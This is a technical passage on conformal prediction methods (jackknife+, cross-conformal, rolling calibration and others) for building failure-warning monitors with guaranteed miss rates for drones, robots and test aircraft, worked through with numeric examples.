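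The sum of the distances to several nearest failures qualifies for the same reason. Cherubin and colleagues use this sum in their faster version of full conformal prediction.

Kernel density estimation also qualifies if the score is minus the total height of the bumps, because a new data point adds a bump and can only lower that score. The precomputed threshold then gives the outer region of the sandwich lemma, so a few isolated failures can again make the system alert everywhere. With the plain nearest-neighbour distance, an isolated failure gives a large but finite radius.

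Kernel scores qualify only if the engineer compares sums rather than averages. Cherubin and colleagues divide the sum by the number of recorded examples of the class, which is harmless in the full method because every score has the same number of bumps. But a recorded failure's score computed before the flight uses N−1 bumps, while a new state's score uses N. Adding a distant new state can lower the average bump height and so raise the score, which breaks the first step of the proof.

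The distance to the average position of the other failures has the same problem. If the only failures are at 0 and 2, the failure at 0 has a score of 2. Adding a failure at 10 moves the average of the others to 6, which raises that score to 6. A threshold computed before the new failure was added could be too low, and the system might miss more failures than the user allowed.

The average can also describe failures poorly when they fall into several groups. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) suggests measuring the distance to cluster centres instead, but warns that the clusters must be recomputed for each calibration example to keep the data exchangeable. This takes a lot of computation, and a precomputed threshold can't replace it because a new point can move a centre away from an old one.

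### Learned representations need separate data

Comparing camera images pixel by pixel is often a poor way to judge whether two situations are alike. For the drone that flies through a gate, Feldman and colleagues converted each image from 7,500 numbers (50 by 50 pixels in three colours) to 400, then measured distances between the converted images. If φ is the conversion, the distance between a recorded failure xᵢ and a new state x is d(φ(xᵢ), φ(x)).

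This is another measure of difference, so Theorem V.1 covers it, provided that φ was trained without the error states used for calibration. Feldman and colleagues learned the conversion from safe flights, which meets this condition. Their alternative, an existing image model called CLIP that they left unchanged, also meets it.

Training φ on the error states would bring back the problem that the word "other" in step 1 avoids. In the worst case, a flexible model learns to give every recorded failure the same description. The distances between them are then all 0, and so is r. The next failure wasn't in the training data, so it gets a somewhat different description and the system misses it.

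This condition limits which learning methods are useful. *Large margin nearest neighbour*, one of the methods that Feldman and colleagues list, uses class labels to bring examples of the same class closer together and move different classes apart. It is a natural choice for distinguishing failures from safe states, but it needs labelled failures for training, so the engineer has to split the recorded failures between training and calibration or find more.

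Choosing a distance measure by hand can have the same effect. If an engineer tries ten ways of weighting position against velocity and keeps the one with the smallest r, the chosen measure is partly fitted to the recorded failures, and the threshold is again likely to be too low. Picking the measure with the fewest false alarms doesn't avoid this, because the false alarm rate depends on r, which comes from the same failures. The engineer has to choose a measure before looking at the calibration failures, or use a separate set of failures to choose it.

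## Reusing the data with any trained detector

The nearest-neighbour method can use the same failures for training and calibration because adding a data point never raises another point's score. A neural network lacks this property, and full conformal prediction would have to retrain it for every new state. A compromise is to train several detectors before take-off, each without some of the failures, and to calibrate each detector on the failures left out of its training. The main methods of this kind are cross-conformal prediction and the *jackknife+*, which is named after an old statistical technique that leaves out one data point at a time.

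### One detector for each failure left out

The leave-one-out version works with any procedure that turns a set of failures, and any number of safe runs, into a score.

1. For each of the N recorded failures, train a detector on the other N−1.
2. Score the left-out failure with that detector.
3. In flight, score the current state with all N detectors, and count the detectors under which it scores higher than the left-out failure.
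4. Stay silent only if this count is at least (1−α)(N+1). Otherwise, alert.

The user chooses α. In full conformal prediction, α is the guaranteed maximum miss rate, but here that maximum can be almost twice as high.

An annotator stopped the four flights when the drone was 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0 metres to the right of the gate's centre. Suppose the detector learns the average position of its training failures and scores each state by its distance from that average. With α = 20%, the system stays silent only if the new state scores higher in all four comparisons.

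| Failure left out | Average of the other three | Score of the left-out failure | Score of a new state at 3.2 m | Score of a new state at 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 2.17 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 2.83 |
| 1.4 m | 2.03 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 2.97 |
| 2.1 m | 1.80 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| 3.0 m | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 3.50 |

The state at 3.2 metres scores higher in only three of the four comparisons, so the system alerts. The state at 5.0 metres scores higher in all four, so the system doesn't alert. Each detector has its own threshold and was trained on neither of the two states being compared, which avoids the risk of using a single precomputed threshold with this score.

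With 30 failures, the engineer trains 30 detectors before the flight, and the system runs all 30 on every new state. Full conformal prediction would train 31 models for each state. Random forests require even less computation because each tree learns from a random sample of the data. The engineer can train one large forest and, for each left-out failure, use only the trees whose samples excluded it. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) develops this idea for ensembles of any kind.

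The training procedure must not depend on the order of the failures. The procedure includes every choice made using those failures. If the engineer picks a network's size by checking which size best separates the recorded failures, that check has to be repeated in each of the 30 fits, without the left-out failure.

### Why the miss rate can be nearly twice α

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved the bound for prediction intervals in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. They note that the proof also covers cross-conformal prediction, which includes the warning rule above. The proof compares the failures in pairs, as in a tournament.

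Suppose the new state is the next failure, which makes N+1 failures in total. For each pair of failures, a detector trained on the other N−1 scores both, and we compare the two scores. The comparisons that involve the new failure are exactly the N comparisons in step 3. We call a failure *strange* if it has the higher score in at least (1−α)(N+1) of its comparisons, so the system misses the new failure exactly when it is strange.

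A strange failure can go without a win in at most

N − (1−α)(N+1) = α(N+1) − 1

of its games. If there are S strange failures, they play S(S−1)/2 games among themselves, and in each game at least one of the two players doesn't win. Therefore

S(S−1)/2 ≤ S × (α(N+1) − 1), which gives S ≤ 2α(N+1) − 1.

By exchangeability, the new failure is no more likely to be strange than any other. Dividing by N+1 gives

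Pr(no alert | failure) ≤ 2α − 1/(N+1).

The published theorem rounds this up to 2α.

The factor of two comes from circular results. If one fixed score ranked all the failures, only the top two could have at most one loss. In the tournament, a different detector decides each game, so three failures A, B and C can beat all the others while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which leaves each with one loss. More generally, if a strange failure can lose up to m games, a ranking allows at most m+1 strange failures and a tournament allows at most 2m+1.

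Such circles may be rare with real detectors, but no proof can rule them out for every detector, because Barber and colleagues construct a data distribution and a training procedure for which the miss rate approaches 2α as the data set grows.

### What 30 failures can guarantee

Judged only by its bound of 2α, the jackknife+ seems to gain nothing over splitting the data. With 30 failures, the smallest α that doesn't make the system alert all the time is 1/31, so the lowest miss rate the jackknife+ can usefully guarantee is 2/31, or 6.5%. A half split, which trains on 15 failures and calibrates on 15, can guarantee 1/16, or 6.3%.

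The proof gives a better figure, though the paper doesn't work it out. At α = 1/31, the bound is 2/31 − 1/31 = 1/31, or 3.2%, which is about half the figure for the half split and the same as for the nearest-neighbour method. The bound is 1/31 because the system misses a failure at this setting only if that failure wins all 30 of its games, and only one player in a tournament can do that.

The factor of two starts to matter at higher miss rates. The next table shows how many recorded failures may score at least as high as a new state before the system has to alert. The figure in brackets is the average miss rate expected without ties or circular results.

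| Guaranteed miss rate | Half split | Jackknife+ | Nearest-neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | always alerts | 0 of 30 (3.2%) | 0 of 30 (3.2%) |
| 10% | 0 of 15 (6.3%) | 1 of 30 (6.5%) | 2 of 30 (9.7%) |
| 20% | 2 of 15 (18.8%) | 2 of 30 (9.7%) | 5 of 30 (19.4%) |

With the jackknife+, a user who insists on a proven miss rate of at most 20% will typically get a system that misses about 10% of failures and raises more false alarms than a 20% miss rate would require. The half split comes much closer to the requested rate, but its detector is trained on 15 failures instead of 29. Which of the two raises fewer false alarms depends on how much the extra failures improve the detector. If the user accepts the typical miss rate as good enough, they can set α to the desired rate, and the jackknife+ then has the better detector and the finer choice of thresholds.

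### Why the plain jackknife has no guarantee

The older jackknife keeps the left-out scores but compares them all with one score for the new state, from a detector trained on all N failures. This is attractive in flight because the system runs one detector with one fixed threshold. However, the left-out scores come from detectors trained on only N−1 failures.

Suppose a software fault adds 100 to every score whenever the number of training failures is even. With 30 recorded failures, the leave-one-out detectors train on 29 and work normally. The final detector trains on all 30, so it scores every new state 100 too high, and the system misses almost every failure. The jackknife+ never compares scores from two different detectors, so the fault does no harm. Barber and colleagues prove that the plain jackknife can have zero coverage, using a similar example in which models are always less accurate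 with N data points than with N−1.

Ordinary least squares can behave almost as badly. One simulation used 100 data points and a target of 90% coverage, and varied the number of input variables from 5 to 200. With 100 variables, where removing one data point can change the whole fit, the plain jackknife covered only about half of the new points. The jackknife+ stayed at about 90%, with intervals only slightly wider. With far fewer or far more than 100 variables, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

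The nearest-neighbour method of Feldman and colleagues is a plain jackknife, but it is safe because the additional failure can only lower the new state's score.

A third variant, the *jackknife-minmax*, removes the factor of two for any detector. It alerts if the lowest of the new state's N scores is at or below the k-th lowest left-out score, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉. Each of the N+1 failures has a lowest score across its games, and these lowest scores are exchangeable. If the system misses the new failure, that failure's lowest score is above at least k of the left-out scores, and so above the lowest scores of those failures. By exchangeability, this happens with probability at most α, so the miss rate is at most α.

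The minmax version gives extra alerts. In the paper's tests, its intervals were generally too wide. With 30 failures and α = 1/31, it guarantees the same maximum miss rate as the jackknife+, 3.2%, and never gives fewer alerts, so it has no advantage there.

### Training only a few detectors

Thirty fits may be too many for a large network. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, proposed dividing the data into a few groups, or *folds*, and training one model for each fold on the rest of the data. A warning system can then compare the new state with each recorded failure by scoring both with the detector that didn't train on that failure's fold. With ten folds, each detector trains on 90% of the failures, and all of the failures are still used for calibration.

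At first, Vovk supported the method only with experiments on a collection of emails and had no proof. The difficulty is that cross-conformal prediction in effect averages the p-values from the different folds, and an average of valid p-values need not be valid. Suppose that whenever the first of two folds gives a p-value P below 10%, the second gives 10% − P, and otherwise they agree. Each p-value is valid on its own, but their average is 5% whenever P is below 10%, so a system that stays silent when the average is 5% or less misses 10% of failures. Vovk (2020) points out in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* that doubling the average always fixes this, which is the same factor of two as in the tournament.

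*CV+* is the corresponding method for predicting a number. It differs from cross-conformal prediction mainly in that it always returns a single interval. With K equal folds, both have a miss rate of at most 2α plus the smaller of

2(1 − 1/K)/(N/K + 1) and (1 − K/N)/(K + 1).

The addition is zero for leave-one-out and never exceeds √(2/N), which is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 data points. With 30 failures, it is 6.1 points for ten folds and 13.9 points for five, so five folds can guarantee a miss rate of about 20% at best. An engineer with 30 failures who needs a proven bound should therefore train all 30 leave-one-out detectors if possible.

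Vovk's 2020 note avoids the doubling by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the new state belongs with the recorded failures. The probability that it reaches 1/ε is then at most ε, so a system that stays silent only at 1/ε or above has a miss rate of at most ε. The average of several e-values is also an e-value. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) adds that the result hardly depends on how the data are split into folds. With few failures, though, the method can't guarantee a low miss rate without always alerting. A conformal e-value from a fold of m failures can't exceed m+1. Five folds of six failures each therefore give an average of at most 7, and the system always alerts unless ε is at least 1/7, or about 14%.

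### Typical miss rates and stable detectors

In practice, the miss rate usually stays close to α. Barber and colleagues tested six methods on three public data sets, which record crime in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts and medical care for 33,005 people. They trained ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on 200 randomly chosen data points, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated each test 20 times. The jackknife and the jackknife+ came very close to 90%. Split conformal prediction had reasonable coverage, but its intervals were sometimes significantly wider. The plain jackknife usually had the narrowest intervals, followed by the jackknife+, ten-fold CV+ and split conformal prediction. None of these tests used as few as 30 data points.

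The explanation lies in *algorithmic stability*. A detector is stable in the relevant sense if removing one training failure rarely changes the score of an unrelated new state by more than a small amount η. All N detectors then score the new state almost identically, so circular results become rare. If ν is the probability of a larger change, the paper's theorem, carried over to warnings, gives these bounds:

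- For the plain jackknife with a threshold raised by η, the miss rate is at most α + 2√ν.
- For the jackknife+ with thresholds raised by 2η, it is at most α + 4√ν.

The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts the average value of the nearest K data points. Removing a point changes the prediction only if that point is one of the K, which happens with probability K/N, so η is 0 and ν is K/N. With one neighbour and 30 data points, the addition for the plain jackknife is 2√(1/30), or 37 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 40,000 data points. The theorem helps to explain the good results on large data sets, but it can't be used to certify a detector trained on a few dozen failures.

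This kind of stability does not cover the score of a failure that the detector trained on. Removing a distant training point barely changes a nearest-neighbour model's prediction, but removing the training point at which the prediction is made changes it completely. Calibrating on the training failures would also require each failure's score to stay nearly the same when that failure is removed from the training data.

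*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* finds that, under a stability assumption, leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction and full conformal prediction become equivalent as the data grow. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves a similar equivalence between the jackknife and the jackknife+.

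The jackknife+ bound is also only marginal, so stability matters even more for the one system an engineer builds. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients, restates the result that an individual jackknife+ predictor can have arbitrarily low coverage unless the training procedure is stable, so the 59-failure rule does not apply to jackknife+.

### Training once and estimating the refits

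Another group of methods approximates full conformal prediction by training a single detector on all the failures and then estimating how the detector would have changed if its training data had also included the new state.

*Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) uses a mathematical bound on that change. For each recorded failure, the method needs a number τ such that adding the new state to the training data changes the failure's score by at most τ. It also needs such a τ for the new state's own score. In a warning system, the engineer would add each failure's τ to that failure's score, subtract the new state's τ from the new state's score, and then apply the usual rule. The system would still give every alert that the full method gives, so the miss rate is at most α, with no factor of two. Lee and Zhang's method needs one fit in total, while an earlier method,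 in *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets*, needs a new fit for each new case.

All of this requires a τ that someone can calculate. For models that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty of strength λ, Lee and Zhang derive

τ = 2γν(ρ + ρ̄) / (λ(N+1)),

where γ, ν, ρ and ρ̄ limit how steeply the score, the model's output and the loss can change. If all four constants are 1 and λ is 0.1, τ is about 1.3 for 30 failures and 0.013 for 3,000. If scores typically range from 0 to 1, the correction for 30 failures makes the system alert on everything.

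The second formula covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which adjusts the model after each data point. There τ is the number of passes through the data times the step size times similar constants. It doesn't shrink as data accumulate unless the engineer reduces the step size or the number of passes. The formula assumes a convex loss. Neural networks don't have one, but Lee and Zhang give a separate bound for them.

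*Influence functions* replace the guaranteed limit with an estimate. They estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one data point were added or removed, using the slope of the loss at that point and the curvature of the total loss around the trained model. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022) assumes that the Hessian, the matrix describing this curvature, exists and is invertible. This assumption often fails for a network with more parameters than data points, because many changes to its parameters leave the loss the same.

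Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, use a simpler curvature matrix, which the penalty on large parameters makes invertible. They also treat the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. If φ is the slope of the network's output at the new input, H the curvature matrix and e the prediction error there, the estimated shift in the parameters is

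e/(1 + h) × H⁻¹φ, where h = φᵀH⁻¹φ.

For a linear model with a squared penalty, the method reproduces full conformal prediction exactly. For a network, its accuracy is limited by that of the linear approximation. Tailor and colleagues report intervals that are often tighter than those from split conformal prediction, both on standard regression tasks and on locating objects in images. They report the intended coverage "in most cases", which is weaker than a guarantee.

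### Scoring each failure before learning from it

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) avoids both refits and approximations. Its method suits a detector that learns from one failure at a time. The detector scores each new failure before training on it. The system then compares a new state's score with each recorded failure's score, computing both with the version of the detector that existed just before it trained on that failure. It gives no warning if the new state scores higher in at least (1−α)(N+1) comparisons, as in the jackknife+.

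The miss rate is again at most 2α − 1/(N+1). Unlike the jackknife+, this method allows training to depend on the order of the failures in any way. Cheng and colleagues show that the factor of two is unavoidable here too, but that the miss rate approaches α if the detector stabilizes early and later failures seldom change which of two states scores higher.

They tested the method in three settings:

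- In linear regression with 200 variables and 40,000 data points, average coverage over 100 repetitions was extremely close to the target. A second comparison used up to 5,000 data points and 400 repetitions, and the intervals became substantially narrower than split conformal ones as data accumulated, with similar coverage.
- A five-class classifier trained on 10,000 points also came close to its targets, although the model fluctuated during training.
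- A small image network read each of 60,000 handwritten digits once, and the researchers measured coverage on 1,000 other images. It was reasonable throughout, but this was a single training run, so it doesn't test a guarantee that averages over many.

A dataset of 30 failures is far from meeting these conditions. The first comparison uses a detector trained on no failures, and half of the comparisons use detectors trained on fewer than 15. Such comparisons are weak evidence of whether a new state resembles a failure. The bound still holds, but there are probably more false alarms. The system also has to store and run 30 versions of the detector.

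Unlike the jackknife+, rolling calibration has a bound on the individual system's miss rate that doesn't assume stability. If failures are independent, the miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(α²(N+1))) with probability 1−δ. The square-root term is large, and with α and δ both at 5%, it takes almost a million failures to fall to five percentage points.

### Severity and anomaly detection

The same ideas apply when failures differ in severity. Conformal risk control, which limits the average severity of missed failures, normally sets its threshold from held-out data. In *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2024) replace the held-out set with cross-validation, so every data point is used for both training and calibration. They build on the jackknife-minmax and prove a bound on the average risk.

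Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, apply leave-one-out, cross-validated and bootstrap calibration to detectors that learn only from normal data. The bootstrap version trains each detector on a random sample drawn with replacement and calibrates it on the points left out of that sample. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration scores. These methods get a score from every normal point instead of only those in a held-out set, so they lower that minimum. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested them with three detectors on eight benchmark data sets. Because the methods calibrate on normal data, they limit false alarms. An engineer who wants to limit misses would calibrate on recorded failures instead.

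Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic and offer no finite-sample proof, which seems too cautious for one of their versions. Their leave-one-out detector in the style of the jackknife+ compares a new case with each calibration point under a model trained on neither, so the tournament argument applies and limits the error for a single test to 2α. But the argument doesn't cover their main aim, which is to test a batch of cases and control the share of false discoveries among the flagged ones.

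### The methods compared

The table assumes 30 recorded failures. All of its guarantees require the failures to be exchangeable, and the last column lists what else each method needs.

| Method | Failures each detector learns from | Model fits | Guaranteed miss rate | Lowest guarantee | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half split | 15 | 1 | α | 6.3% | none |
| Full conformal | all 30, plus the new state | 31 for each new state | α | 3.2% | training ignores order |
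| Nearest-neighbour distance | all 30 | none | α | 3.2% | distance chosen without these failures |
| Plain jackknife | 29, and all 30 for the final detector | 31 | none | none | stability, for a miss rate near α |
| Jackknife+ | 29 | 30 | 2α − 1/31 | 3.2% | training ignores order |
| Jackknife-minmax | 29 | 30 | α | 3.2% | training ignores order |
| Five-fold cross-conformal | 24 | 5 | 2α + 13.9 points | 20% | training ignores order |
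| Rolling calibration | 0 to 29 | 1 pass | 2α − 1/31 | 3.2% | none |
| Stability bounds | all 30 | 1 | α | 3.2%, if the bounds are small enough | known limits on how far one failure can move a score |
| Influence functions | all 30 | 1 | none | none | an accurate estimate of the refitted model |

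## From single states to whole runs

The guarantee on the failure region covers a single error state, but in flight the warning system checks a long series of states. A system that checks a drone's camera image 20 times a second makes 200 checks in a ten-second flight. Successive images are not exchangeable, so a miss-rate bound for the whole flight needs its own proof.

### One error state per failed run

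Feldman and colleagues give the proof in Theorem VI.1. Each run stops when it first reaches an unsafe state, so a failed run always ends at its error state. If the system gives no alert at any point in the run, it gives none at the last state either. Therefore

Pr(no alert during the run | failure) ≤ Pr(no alert at the error state | failure) ≤ ε.

The left inequality holds however strongly the states depend on one another, because every run with no alert at all also has no alert at the end. The right inequality is the guarantee for a single state, which applies because the new error state and the recorded ones come from separate runs. Conformal methods for time series also exist, but they have somewhat weaker guarantees, according to Feldman and colleagues.

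This works only if the system checks the error state. If it looks at only every tenth image to save computing time, it may skip that state, and the proof no longer applies.

The engineer also has to take just one state from each failed run. If someone stores the last ten images of each of 45 failed flights and treats them as 450 failures, the nearest neighbour of almost every image will be another image from the same flight. The distances between neighbours will then be tiny, and so will the alarm radius. A new flight won't come that close to any recorded one, so the system will miss most failures.

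Luo and colleagues' bound applies to each dangerous situation separately. If a drive contains three and ε is 5%, the system misses each one with probability at most 5%, but it may miss at least one with probability up to 15%. In Theorem VI.1, each run counts once, and any alert up to the error state makes that run a hit.

### Alerts before the error state

The proof doesn't count earlier alerts, so the true miss rate can be well below ε. In one simulation by Feldman and colleagues, a drone flew among obstacles that its controller didn't know about, and 52% of the demonstration flights crashed. With ε = 20%, the bound allows unwarned crashes in 10.4% of flights, or about five in 50, but none occurred in 50 test flights with the warning system. If the true rate had been 10.4%, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.4%.

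An engineer could use this slack to lower the threshold. Each failed run would contribute the lowest score among its states up to and including the error state, rather than the error state's own score. The ranking argument then applies to runs, and the k-th lowest of these run scores still gives a miss rate of at most ε. But accidental alerts would now count towards calibration. If most flights pass close to a place where one drone crashed, nearly every run may get its lowest score there, even runs that fail somewhere else for a different reason.

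Detectors calibrated on successful runs commonly reduce each run to its highest anomaly score, and the resulting bound is on false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that this requires the runs to be exchangeable, but not the time steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on full runs for the same reason, and its bound covers a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

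### Choosing ε from the failure rate

Theorem VI.1 is also the basis for the bound εβ on the share of runs that fail without warning, where β is the probability that a run fails. Feldman and colleagues used this bound to choose ε in a later experiment, in which one of them watched 100 simulated drone flights through a furnished room and flagged 52 as unsafe. For a limit of 5% on unwarned failures, ε = 0.05/0.52 = 0.096. (The researchers used this figure for a drone that changes course when warned, where the bound is only a rule of thumb.)

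Feldman and colleagues suggest replacing the estimated 52% with a more cautious upper bound from *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023). The bound is the highest failure rate at which a batch of runs would have no more failures than were observed, with probability at least δ. For 52 failures in 100 runs and δ = 5%, it is about 61%, which lowers ε to a little over 8%. The alarm threshold moves only from the 48th to the 49th lowest of the 52 scores. The correction is proportionally larger when failures are rarer. With 10 failures in 100 runs, the upper bound is about 16%.

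The engineer can use the same flights to choose ε and set the threshold, because the number of failures carries no information about where they happened. But Vincent and colleagues assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator matches reality, so their upper bound may be too low for real flights.

### Alerts early enough to act on

Theorem VI.1 does not guarantee any advance notice. To guarantee a *lead time* of L seconds, the engineer calibrates on the state L seconds before each failure instead of the error state. Feldman and colleagues describe this kind of labelling after the fact, and also mention that an annotator can simply stop runs early. Writing z for the earlier state, the proof becomes

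Pr(no alert at least L seconds before failure | failure) ≤ Pr(no alert at z | failure) ≤ ε.

The run now continues after z, and an alert between z and the failure counts as a miss. A run that fails in its first L seconds has no state z, so the bound doesn't cover it.

A longer lead time usually means more false alarms, because the states before a failure look more like normal operation. Suppose a cart sometimes drives into a wall, and the score is its distance from the wall. An engineer has recorded 19 collisions, each at a constant speed. For ε = 10%, the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If the 18th lowest speed is 2.6 metres per second, the thresholds are:

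| Required lead time | Alert distance | Cart that stops safely 1 m from the wall | Cart that stops safely 3 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | no alert | no alert |
| 0.25 s | 0.65 m | no alert | no alert |
| 1 s | 2.6 m | false alarm | no alert |
| 2 s | 5.2 m | false alarm | false alarm |

The miss-rate bound is 10% in every row. A better score can avoid some of these false alarms. For example, the engineer can divide distance by speed to get the time until impact at the current speed. One second before a collision, this score is always one second. The score of a cart that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and stops 1 metre from the wall never falls below 1.4 seconds, so the cart no longer causes a false alarm at a lead time of one second.

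No score helps if the sensors don't pick up what is about to go wrong. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a camera-based model predicted a chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also had a touch sensor, it made such a low prediction for only one of the movements that caused a spill. With the camera alone, to catch even half of the spills in advance, an alarm must go off at a predicted chance below 20%, and it will probably also go off for many empty bottles.

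Training can also focus on the period before failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, studied robots whose controllers turn images and written instructions into movements. They define the onset of failure as an obvious mistake, or a stall that requires someone to step in, and count an alert as early if it comes by then. Their detector learns only from the part of each failed run before the onset, because later states would teach it to recognize runs that have already failed. At the same false alarm rate, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best competing trained detector.

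An early average alert time is not enough to show that a detector is good. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a useless detector, one that sounds the alarm at the start of every run, has an excellent detection time.

### A quarter of a second in flight tests

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the lead-time method to test flights, in which pilots perform aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. In their simulation, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight fails if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft's parameters vary at random from flight to flight, so the same manoeuvre is sometimes safe and sometimes not.

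The researchers simulated flights until they had 50 failures, and required an alert at least 0.25 seconds before each failure. The system works in three stages:

1. It takes the last three readings, 0.05 seconds apart. Each has six numbers, covering the aircraft's motion, its sideways acceleration and the positions of its control surfaces.
2. A linear formula forecasts the same six numbers 0.25 seconds ahead.
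3. The system compares the forecast with forecasts from past flights, using the squared distance to the nearest failure minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state.

The failure forecasts come from readings taken 0.25 seconds before each recorded failure. The researchers fitted the linear formula to safe flights only, which left all 50 failures for the nearest-neighbour comparison and its calibration.

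They built the system from ten separate data sets, each with 50 failures, and tested it on 500 flights. They also tested four alternatives with the same calibration:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, using the forecast | few false alarms over the range of ε |
| Nearest neighbours, using the 18 raw readings | more false alarms |
| Nearest neighbours, using a general-purpose compression of the readings to six numbers | more false alarms |
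| Current sideways acceleration | more false alarms |
| Forecast sideways acceleration | fewer false alarms |

The forecast sideways acceleration did better because it directly measures how close the aircraft will come to the known safety limit of 0.5 g, while the nearest-neighbour score relies on 50 failures to show which of the six numbers matter. The researchers argue that such a tailored score may not be available when safety depends on an expensive structural analysis or a pilot's judgement. The forecast seems to be the more important part of the method, since it improved both kinds of score.

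Average miss rates stayed below ε, except with the forecast sideways acceleration, where the average slightly exceeded it. The researchers attribute this to the small number of fits. That is plausible because, with 50 failures and ε = 10%, the miss rate of one system has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the average over ten systems has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

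In the plotted example of a failed flight, the p-value peaks about 0.25 seconds before the failure, because the calibration states come from that moment. The last states before a failure may look less like the calibration states, so a system of this kind should keep its alarm on once it has sounded.

The study is a proof of concept with one manoeuvre and a linear model of the aircraft. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so a pilot would probably need more than a quarter of a second's warning. The same mathematical proof covers a longer lead time, but the forecast would be less accurate and false alarms would probably increase.

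### Failures as the labeller defines them

When a person labels the runs, the guarantee covers whatever that person would flag. In the room with furniture, the labeller flagged flights that passed too close above the table, flew through the ladder or came too near the gate. The resulting failure region extends out from the front of the obstacles, because the labeller stopped flights before they hit anything.

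The bound does not cover accidents that the labeller overlooks. Suppose 50 of 200 flights end in a crash, and the labeller flags 45 of them and no other flights. At ε = 5%, the system should miss at most 2.25 of the 45 on average, but it may give no alert for any of the other five. It would then miss up to 14.5% of real crashes on average while meeting its 5% guarantee. A labeller's standards can also drift. If someone becomes stricter after watching 100 videos, early and late error states are no longer exchangeable.

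Several labellers can share the work if they agree on what counts as unsafe. To check this for two labellers, Feldman and colleagues propose building a failure region from each one's error states and measuring what fraction of the other's error states it contains. If both fractions are close to 1 − ε, the engineer can pool the data. Otherwise the labellers probably disagree, and the engineer can keep both regions and alert when a state falls in either. The miss rate is then at most ε by either labeller's definition.

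Suppose one labeller objects to flights that pass through the ladder or close above the table, and the other objects only to those through the ladder. The first labeller's region will contain most of the second's error states, but the second's region will miss many of the first's. Comparing in both directions therefore also shows which labeller has the broader definition of an error.

The check can be misleading when there are few failures. Suppose two labellers have identical standards and 25 error states each, with ε = 10%. For a score fixed in advance and without ties, there is a 9% chance that one labeller's region contains 20 or fewer (at most 80%) of the other's error states. The check can also miss real disagreement if the score is poor, because a poor score can produce a failure region that covers most of the room and so contains almost any error state. Feldman and colleagues had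 a single author label the data in each of their human-labelled experiments, so they did not try the check on real disagreements.

Keeping the regions separate causes more false alarms and leaves less data for each region. With 25 failures from each of two labellers, the smallest ε each region can support is 3.8%, compared with 2.0% for the pooled 50. If the labellers disagree, pooling their failures bounds only the average miss rate across the two definitions. When each labeller supplies half of the failures, an average of 5% could be 10% by one person's definition and zero by the other's.

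## False alarms and what determines them

The miss-rate bound holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. The threshold has to be so high to catch the promised share of failures that many safe cases also score at or below it.

### Overlapping scores

Suppose the scores of failures follow a bell curve, and the scores of safe cases follow another of the same width with a higher average. With unlimited recorded failures, the threshold sits where a fraction ε of failure scores lie above it. The false alarm rate is the share of safe scores at or below that point. It depends on ε and on the distance between the two averages, here in standard deviations:

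| Distance between averages | False alarms at ε = 10% | At ε = 5% | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

In the first row, the two curves coincide, so the system has to alert on 95% of safe cases to catch 95% of failures. At a distance of 3, lowering ε from 5% to 1% nearly triples the false alarms. Luo and colleagues also point out, without assuming bell curves, that for a given score the overlap between safe and unsafe cases limits how low both error rates can be at the same time, even with infinite calibration data.

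Having few recorded failures raises the average false alarm rate. With 19 failures and ε = 5%, the threshold is the highest recorded score. The average miss rate is exactly 5%, the same as with unlimited data, but at a distance of 3 the average false alarm rate rises from 8.8% to about 15%. The rate rises because the highest of 19 scores varies a lot from one data set to the next, and an unusually high threshold adds more false alarms than an unusually low one prevents.

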